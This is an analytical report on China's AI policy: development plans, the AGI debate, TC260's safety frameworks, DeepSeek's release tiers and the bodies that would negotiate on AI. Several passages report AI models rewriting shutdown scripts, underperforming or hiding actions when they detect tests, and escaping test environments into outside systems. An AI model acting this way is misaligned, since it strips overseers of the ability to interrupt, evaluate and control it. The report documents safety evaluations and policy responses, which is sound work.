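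Planners have more control over the second link, computing power, and much of the plan is about wasting less of it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, says local officials had raced to build data centres without checking for electricity supply or customers. The plan gives central authorities more say over where new ones go, and a national network is meant to send work to idle machines. Planners also want organisations to move from their own scattered servers to large public clouds. Schaefer cites CAICT's estimate of China's cloud utilisation rate, about 28 per cent against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, so it is trying to make better use of computing power.

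The plan calls for more efficient model training and for developing general-purpose models alongside industry-specific ones. It also backs open-source development. Charles Sun thinks open source is attractive partly because computing power is scarce. In his view, a company short of it can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency, which also serves the state's goals.

China has long struggled to move from models to everyday use. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out that universities and state institutes make a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to pick them up. The new plan devotes a whole chapter to making companies the main innovators, which he takes as an admission that the problem is getting worse. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated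 by CSET, sets out the follow-up policy for factories. Officials will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

AI's effect on productivity is the least certain part of the strategy. Planners expect output per worker to grow faster than GDP, as it did in 2025, but give no estimate of how much AI will contribute. Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit and that the local governments promoting AI Plus are short of cash. She would judge the policy more by productivity per worker in each industry than by how many robots firms have installed. Graylin reports that chatbots and general assistants earn little in China, and that foreign demand now drives growth.

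Better AI might not fix weak demand in China's economy, which the Five-Year Plan describes as one of "strong supply and weak demand". Automation raises supply, so it could make the imbalance worse unless wages and spending rise too. Youth unemployment was already 19 per cent when VandeHei wrote in September 2026. But the population has shrunk for four years in a row, and machines that replace missing workers would be welcome. AI Safety in China finds that the new plan repeatedly mentions jobs and promises retraining and closer monitoring of AI's effects on the labour market.

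### "Exploring pathways towards AGI development"

Much of the foreign debate about the plan is about half a sentence in a passage on algorithms. There, planners encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. AI Safety in China translates the same words as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. The term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023.

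The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can refer to human-level AI or merely to AI with many uses, because *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers the second reading, in which *tongyong* describes what the tool is for and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this reading was safe in 2017 but no longer is. The new plan covers general-purpose large models separately, in the next sentence, so "general AI" should mean something else. The argument is a good one, because China already has general-purpose models that anyone there with a phone can download, and planners would have little need to explore pathways to them.

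Even so, the drafters may not have used "AGI" the way a Californian developer would. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. AGI of that kind would be the ultimate product of AI Plus rather than a departure from it.

The wording on AGI is also cautious. Planners want to "explore" it, while they want to "accelerate" dozens of other things, and the plural "pathways" leaves open which method will work. Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, in effect its task list for the year, does not mention AGI.

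In a less noticed line of the plan, under brain science and beside research on brain disease, planners say they will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Building is a stronger commitment than exploring, and a system modelled on the brain sounds closer to human-level AI than to a versatile chatbot. But the line is one item in a long list of research projects, and planners gave it no date, budget or responsible agency.

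### Is Beijing racing towards human-level AI?

Some analysts think China is racing to build AGI and that its talk of practical uses distracts foreigners from this. Others think Americans have mostly imagined the race. Both groups have real evidence, partly because they are often looking at different people.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that China is in an AI race. It says Chinese strategy depends on both frontier breakthroughs and wide use, and that officials expect each to strengthen the other. As evidence, it cites AGI initiatives by Beijing and other local governments since 2020. It also says the AI Plus opinions contain "AGI-linked targets", but this is hard to reconcile with the text, where the goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 are about adoption and the economy.

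Research institutes provide better evidence. Hannas, Chang and Chou report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded AI institutes are looking for routes to AGI other than large language models, in which an AI system learns by acting in real surroundings. If they are right, some of what looks like industrial policy for robots is also AGI research, and foreign observers who count only giant language-model training runs will miss it.

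Company leaders are increasingly open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build AGI. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told a state-backed forum that developers could see an "actionable path" to models that improve themselves. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that senior policymakers were present. By November the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports. The writer's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in human-level AI, but not yet in AI far beyond it.

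Those who doubt that China is racing to AGI rely mostly on what the government has written and funded. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that Beijing puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), by Kyle Chan, accepts that Chinese firms are racing, but over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Participants in a Davos panel took a similar view in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, though Chinese speakers at Davos have good reason to sound unthreatening. The AI Plus opinions are better evidence because, like the 2017 plan, they were written for officials at home. They set numerical targets for adoption but none for AGI.

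State funding does not show whether the government wants to put AI in every factory or train the world's most capable model, because chip subsidies and very large computing clusters would help with both. The Five-Year Plan provides only for feasibility studies of the largest clusters, and no public budget for a national AGI project has been found. Chan notes that American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, and China has nothing on that scale.

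The performance of Chinese models does not show whether China is a fast follower or a determined racer short of chips, since either could end up half a year behind the American frontier. That is about where most of the experts VandeHei consulted in September 2026 put Chinese models, which were built with a fraction of the investment, though he warns that there is no solid way to measure the gap. Chinese firms made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to AI. Opinions about the trend vary. Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reports that in January Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". After the Chinese start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July,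 China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) described a growing perception that China was "no longer merely catching up".

The chip shortage is the main reason the dispute is hard to resolve. A government that cannot buy enough advanced chips will emphasise efficiency and practical uses whether or not it would prefer a race, so China's current strategy may reflect what its leaders want or only what the shortage allows. How officials allocate scarce domestic chips would be more revealing. If they gave most of them to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs, the case for a race would be much stronger. Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's new system to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecoms operators, state-owned companies and laboratories that need fully domestic equipment. That distribution looks more like a policy of wide use.

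In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including some unreleased ones, though Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. The reports suggest that adoption is not Beijing's only goal, because such limits would keep foreign customers from using China's best models.

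On balance, the central government mainly prioritizes wide use of AI and treats AGI as a possibility worth some research, while several leading companies want to build it. The government's priorities could change quickly, because officials have already heard the case for self-improving AI from their own industry, and more chips would make a race to AGI more feasible.

### What each strategy would mean for diplomacy

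A government that bets on wide use could accept some limits on frontier AI without giving up much of what it had planned. If China and the United States agreed to cap the largest training runs, Chinese clinics, power grids and car factories could carry on with existing models and smaller successors. Beijing's signature would therefore be weak evidence that it feared loss of control. Beijing would give up more by agreeing to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models, because AI Plus and Chinese firms' foreign business both rely on open-weight models. Concern about risk would be a much more plausible motive for that agreement.

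A government that is losing a race might also want talks to gain time. Chinese contacts told Graylin that China was about five years from having usable versions of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips. US congressional projections put a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip, in 2028. Any delay to American developers in those years would help Beijing.

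However, a pause that binds both countries equally preserves the leader's advantage. The country behind gains only if it can keep improving while the leader waits, which could happen if nobody checked compliance or if the agreement capped capability at a fixed level. On the September estimate, American developers would reach that cap about six months before Chinese ones and would then have to wait while their rivals caught up.

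Both strategies thus give Beijing a reason to support talks, so its willingness to attend them is weak evidence of which one it is following. Its response to proposed inspections is better evidence. A government using talks to gain time should resist foreign checks on its data centres, while one that cares mostly about adoption could tolerate checks on a few very large training runs. A refusal would still be ambiguous, since almost any government would hesitate to let a rival's experts into its computing facilities.

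Beijing has also made diplomacy part of AI Plus. Global cooperation is one of the programme's six fields. In March 2026, four months before WAICO's founding ceremony, the Five-Year Plan listed WAICO's creation under that field, along with joint technical standards and support for open-source communities. Chinese AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Graylin. A government that wants its country's models used everywhere therefore has a commercial reason to help write the rules for foreign markets, whatever its leaders believe about losing control of AI.

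## Which AI risks Beijing recognises, and whether it acts on them at home

If China's leaders negotiate because they fear what AI could do, we would expect them to restrain it at home too, where they don't need other governments to agree. Since 2024, Chinese officials have described deceptive and uncontrollable AI in growing detail, but mostly in non-binding guidance. The rules they enforce still mainly cover what chatbots tell the public.

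### From political content to loss of control

China's first binding rules on algorithms dealt with public opinion. In 2022 and 2023 the CAC began requiring companies to register recommendation systems and deepfake tools that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The generative AI rules of July 2023 extended this approach to chatbots. Regulators banned output that threatens state power or national unity, told providers to prevent discrimination and protect personal data, and promised "equal emphasis on development and security". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces that formula to a 2014 declaration by Xi and thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance the two for AI.

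The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a company that trains a model and uses it only internally. This leaves a gap in dealing with loss of control, because a dangerous model would probably emerge in the developer's own laboratory before any customer used it.

Officials began to add other dangers in 2024. That February, in the chatbot standard that CSET translated, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The standard set no test for any of these dangers. In September, TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing organisation that advises on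 AI safety and tests models.

TC260 has revised the framework every September since. It sorts risks into flaws in the technology itself, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describe the first two versions, and the main changes are these:

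| Version | Loss of control | Misuse | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | Malicious users might gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons | No substantial discussion |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; developers should build in circuit breakers | Terrorists might gain weapons knowledge; developers should keep sensitive data out of training | Flaws spread to models built on them; criminals can train malicious versions |
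| 3.0 (September 2026) | Some models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown; AI may speed up its own development | AI makes cyberattacks easier, and agents may launch them unprompted | Users can remove the safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |

Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for people who develop, deploy, operate or use AI. TC260 also asked the regulators of each industry to grade AI systems by their intelligence, purpose and scale. For open-weight models, its only countermeasure was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

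Chinese specialists noticed the change in 2025. In a Chinese-language explainer quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". The Straits Times reports that the CAC's website later carried an expert's interpretation linking the new principle of "preventing loss of control" to human survival.

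### What version 3.0 adds on deception and shutdown

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, shortly before AI talks with the United States. The timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive, because TC260 had launched both earlier versions at the same annual cybersecurity event, on almost the same date.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is beginning to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process escape human prediction and control.

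A boxed passage on unintended autonomous behaviour is more specific. TC260 reports that some models responded to a shutdown order by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script and continuing their task. Some detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. The last case probably refers to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests are valid. It attributes the cases to industry reports and names no models.

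This passage's position in the document is also new evidence. In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a scenario about future AI and listed it under wider effects on society. It still lists escape from human control there, but it now also lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as flaws of models themselves, alongside hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up.

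The document also calls innovation and development the first priority of AI governance. Under supply-chain risks, it accuses "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, of using export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. It therefore treats both American chip policy and deceptive models as AI safety risks. This is less odd in Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security.

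### What developers have to do

Version 3.0 has no legal force of its own. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it "not mandatory" but says regulators may use it as a benchmark. It does have official backing. The notice *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网 (Xinhua's Chinese-language site) says that the CAC guided the drafting and that one of the CAC's technical centres took part.

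Guidance of this kind has turned into standards before. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 took less than four months after version 1.0 to draft a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and it sought partners to write a standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that the plans for technical standards include frontier risks. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, not risks such as shutdown resistance.

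China's national law now also addresses AI risk. In October 2025 legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* took as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It also commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. Developers cannot violate the clause because it assigns all of these tasks to the government.

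The 15th Five-Year Plan gives AI safety political weight but little detail. In its recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee asked for stronger AI governance, including better laws, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. It also listed AI among the new fields in which China should build up its national-security capacity. But none of the plan's headline indicators covers AI, so provincial officials have no AI safety target to meet. A general AI law is further off. In August 2026 the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI said only that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

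In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, the closest regulators have come to a rule on loss of control. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The requirement to improve is hard to enforce because it sets no level that developers must reach.

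Officials admit that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China urgently needed routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors hidden in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. China National Radio's website (央广网) carried his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The admission is credible because an official has little reason to invent a weakness in his own agency's system.

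None of these measures requires companies to test their products for weapons knowledge or loss of control before launch. To launch a chatbot in China, a company still has to show that the chatbot correctly handles thousands of politically sensitive and otherwise prohibited questions.

### What outside tests have found

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks 15 leading developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it was the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The figures include American developers, so the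 trend is not specific to China.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives much more detail on a single Chinese model. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and three rivals: GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They tested it through its public interface, without access to its inner workings. They ran tests with and without guardrails, the extra filters a company adds when it offers a model as a service.

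DeepSeek's model was less capable of serious harm than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas that Concordia tested. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might help users solve problems in laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

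The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. TC260 had described this behaviour two months earlier. When testers tried to defeat the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points.

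Concordia urges caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the exercise as a puzzle and do things it would not do in real work. The 40 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the model can resist shutdown, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do so outside tests.

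DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, although Concordia says the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The unflattering shutdown figure suggests that Concordia did work independently.

Foreign governments have tested Chinese models as well. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. Webster cites a joint US–UK analysis which found that the leading Chinese models were well behind American ones in offensive hacking, but that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations. A state-affiliated Chinese think tank similarly found that most models that write code lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

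Chinese companies publish little of their own safety testing, which leaves outsiders very little to check. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those results were available by launch. The share probably makes the companies look worse than they are, since the sample includes years when dangerous capabilities were a minor concern. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private.

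### What companies have changed

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data, as Concordia AI noted in its newsletter. This was a greater sacrifice than a pledge, because the model may be less useful to network defenders, who also use models to look for software flaws.

DeepSeek went further in its written commitments. On 3 December, a week after Concordia published its assessment, it issued a policy on when it will publish a model's weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will grade each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company will test every candidate for open release without guardrails, because people who download the weights do not get the filters that protect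 the online service.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with the company's red lines, steps to reduce the risk, approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

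DeepSeek's thresholds depend on what its rivals have released. If a rival publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next release may fall from L2 to L1 and avoid the extra conditions. The company can reasonably argue that a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already download. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make it easier for the next one to avoid extra conditions.

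Based on Concordia's results, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have counted as L1 in every area, because it trailed the best open-weight models in all of them. DeepSeek could then have released the weights under standard procedures despite the shutdown result, unless its own evaluation found that behaviour unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for L3 models. The article also reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a risk framework that Concordia co-wrote, so Concordia both tested the model and helped to shape the standard that DeepSeek now applies to itself.

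The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when needed. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether promises that companies write for themselves will hold when safety conflicts with profit. The article also reports that OpenAI had paused some internal training for safety reasons and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's tiers apply to release, so the company can keep training more capable models whatever tier they reach.

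These steps show that some Chinese developers take misuse and loss of control seriously enough to accept trade-offs. They are weaker evidence that Beijing does. The state owns part of DeepSeek and officials may have encouraged the policy, but DeepSeek also has commercial reasons to reassure foreign customers and regulators.

### Why Beijing still allows open-weight releases

Open-weight models are the hardest test of whether Beijing acts on the risks it describes. A developer can withdraw an online service within hours, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The state could stop publication, yet Chinese companies still publish models close to the frontier. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described as matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks. Webster infers that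 officials did not consider GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk.

There is a safety argument for openness. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse what the OpenAI agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. In version 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards.

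Officials have other reasons to tolerate the risk. Open models bring Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and they suit firms that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster adds that Beijing may expect American developers, who are ahead, to encounter any extraordinary danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require specific safeguards.

That is a coherent way to manage a risk one takes seriously, but it works only for dangers that American companies discover and disclose before Chinese models reach the same level. Some dangers may not emerge until many people have used a model for months, and by then a Chinese equivalent could already be in circulation.

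The policy may not last. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 some analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. China introduced export controls on AI that autumn, but Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open weights.

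### Fear for the public and fear for Party rule

"Safety" policies in China can protect people from harm, protect the Communist Party from its opponents, or do both. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid would hurt the public and embarrass the Party, and an engineered pathogen would do the same on a larger scale. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A government worried about its own power would want many of the same precautions against these risks as one trying to protect the public, so a foreign negotiator may not need to know which motive Beijing has.

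The two fears lead to different policies on political speech and on disclosure. China's rules on political speech protect the Party and can keep useful information from the public. Publishing test results benefits people who use a model, but a government interested mainly in control only needs to see the results itself, so the low rate of publication that SemiAnalysis found would not trouble it.

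Open-weight models also pose different risks to the Party and to the public. Webster considers it unlikely that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them, although foreign observers often predict this. Chinese internet users must verify their identity to reach a large audience, censors watch the main platforms, and developers train some political discipline into the weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The Party is therefore fairly well protected, but the public, in China and abroad, is more exposed to criminals who use open models for hacking. Beijing has written binding rules to protect its own authority, but so far it has issued mostly guidance on dangers to the public.

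Sceptics conclude that the language of safety mainly serves control. China Media Project warns that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. Sceptics can also cite the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models. In a separate report, it acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. When officials do sound alarmed, they are often worried about a foreign threat. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Fear of a rival's AI gives a government reason to strengthen its defences and catch up, but not necessarily to restrain its own companies.

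The technical detail in version 3.0 is the best evidence that its warnings are more than a pretext for censorship or an attempt to impress foreigners. Warnings about recursive self-improvement and models that rewrite their shutdown scripts are of no use to censors. The warning about models that behave differently when tested is more ambiguous, since a chatbot could pass a political test and then produce prohibited content after launch. But Chinese law already permits censorship, so the drafters didn't need the other warnings to justify it. They were also writing mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, so a wish to impress foreigners doesn't explain the detail well.

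Parts of the Chinese government are therefore probably sincerely worried about misuse and loss of control, though the extent of their concern is unclear. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Since then, officials have issued longer warnings but few new obligations, which is consistent with that judgement. They may believe that today's Chinese models are not yet dangerous enough to justify stronger measures, and Concordia's results for DeepSeek give that view some support. If that is their reason, they should become stricter as the models improve. An obvious first step would be to make a release test like DeepSeek's compulsory for every Chinese developer, with limits that do not loosen when a competitor publishes something more dangerous.

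## Who speaks for China on AI safety, and what each body wants

What Chinese negotiators ask for on AI depends partly on which part of the government sends them. The officials who write China's most detailed warnings about AI rarely negotiate abroad. TC260 works under the internet regulator, but Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led the Chinese side when the two countries discussed AI in New York in September 2026, China Daily reported.

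### How Beijing decides to hold talks

China's top leaders decide whether to open talks with Washington. Xi and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lower officials then work out who attends and what to discuss, and outsiders see little of this stage. Sheehan warns in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that parts of his map of the bureaucracy are informed speculation.

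Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of putting one in charge, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, oversees internet regulation. Ding Xuexiang handles science and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing handles industry, and He Lifeng handles finance and the trade talks.

Which body leads for China probably shapes the agenda. Geopolitechs pointed out that the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the 2024 Geneva talks, although its arms control department normally negotiates on AI governance. Officials who manage relations with Washington are likely to want a calm meeting. In New York in September 2026, AI was one item alongside tariffs and investment, according to the commerce ministry's account in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *China calls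 for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a science vice-minister spoke at the United Nations in May 2026 mainly about capacity building, meaning help for developing countries to use AI.

A delegate's rank is a poor guide to how seriously Beijing takes the risks of AI. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a science vice-minister and former AI researcher, to the 2023 Bletchley summit, which concentrated on catastrophic dangers. It sent a more senior official, vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, to the 2025 Paris summit, which gave those dangers much less attention. Sheehan partly attributes the difference in rank to Chinese leaders' belief that Britain had invited them at the last minute, while France had invited them early and at leader level.

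### What each body does and probably wants

The tasks and expertise of the main bodies are largely on record, but their interests have to be inferred from their work because Chinese agencies rarely argue in public about foreign talks.

| Body | Task | Technical knowledge | Likely interest in talks (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China; the head of its arms control department is "coordinator for AI affairs" | Little of its own; relies on outside experts | International standing, influence over rules, steady relations |
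| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding AI rules | Strong on testing content; growing on frontier risks | Learning test methods while keeping foreigners out of content control |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, leads AI Plus, reportedly coordinates AI policy | Computing infrastructure and chips, not model safety | Agreements that do not slow adoption |
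| Science ministry | Advises Party leaders on science; funds major projects | Research and long-term trends | Scientific exchange |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Tests models through its institute CAICT | Standards that suit Chinese companies |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade measures | No documented expertise in frontier models | Relief from US controls; bargaining power |
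| State security and public security ministries | Intelligence; cybercrime and network protection | Strong on software vulnerabilities | Protection from AI-enabled attacks without revealing their own methods |
| Military | Develops and uses military AI | Cyber operations; tracks commercial breakthroughs | Fewer accidents without limits on useful weapons |

The division of labour has changed as AI has become more important to the economy. The CAC played only a marginal role when the science ministry ran the 2017 plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Sheehan reports that leaders made the planning commission the coordinator after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind. Beijing never announced this, but the commission has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023. It also issued an initiative with the CAC in July 2026, which DigiChina asked specialists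 to assess.

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who can test advanced models usually lack the power to act on the results. China's Foreign Ministry can promise cooperation, but it cannot give orders to the CAC, the planners or the army. The commerce ministry has leverage through export controls, though higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. The US government centre that tests frontier models cannot block their release.

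The CAC comes closest in China to combining regulatory power with technical expertise. It can block a launch, oversees technical bodies, and has a short route to Xi through Cai Qi. But its tests have focused on political content, and as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience dealing with foreign officials on technical questions. He would have it lead a working group on testing rather than the whole delegation.

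The gap could matter in an emergency. In mid-November 2026, two months after agreeing on an incident channel, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists at CNCERT, the cyber emergency centre under the CAC, could probably understand a warning about an escaped AI agent, but a trade official would first have to find someone who could interpret it.

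### How China got an AI safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, at Bletchley in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to reconstruct how Chinese experts sought an equivalent. Several of these experts welcomed the idea on a panel at a Beijing AI conference in June 2024. In July, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as high-level support.

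The Biden administration's plan to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes that November gave China a deadline for creating its own. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed the United Nations a slide with a similar name in September.

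The bureaucracy was still deciding when the network met without China. It eventually chose an association of existing organisations, CnAISDA. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted this as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Two of its members organised the event, according to Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

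The Asia Society lists six members:

- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- CCID, the other industry ministry institute that measures the AI sector

CCID differs from the other members in that it coordinates industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and has done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent development interests among members concerned with safety. The US government has put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist, which makes cooperation with American institutes awkward.

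CnAISDA's relationship to the state is deliberately vague. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said the government had supported the association's creation, and that an official from the planning commission confirmed this in July 2025. Sheehan's contacts told him that the association is under the planning commission but not formally part of the government.

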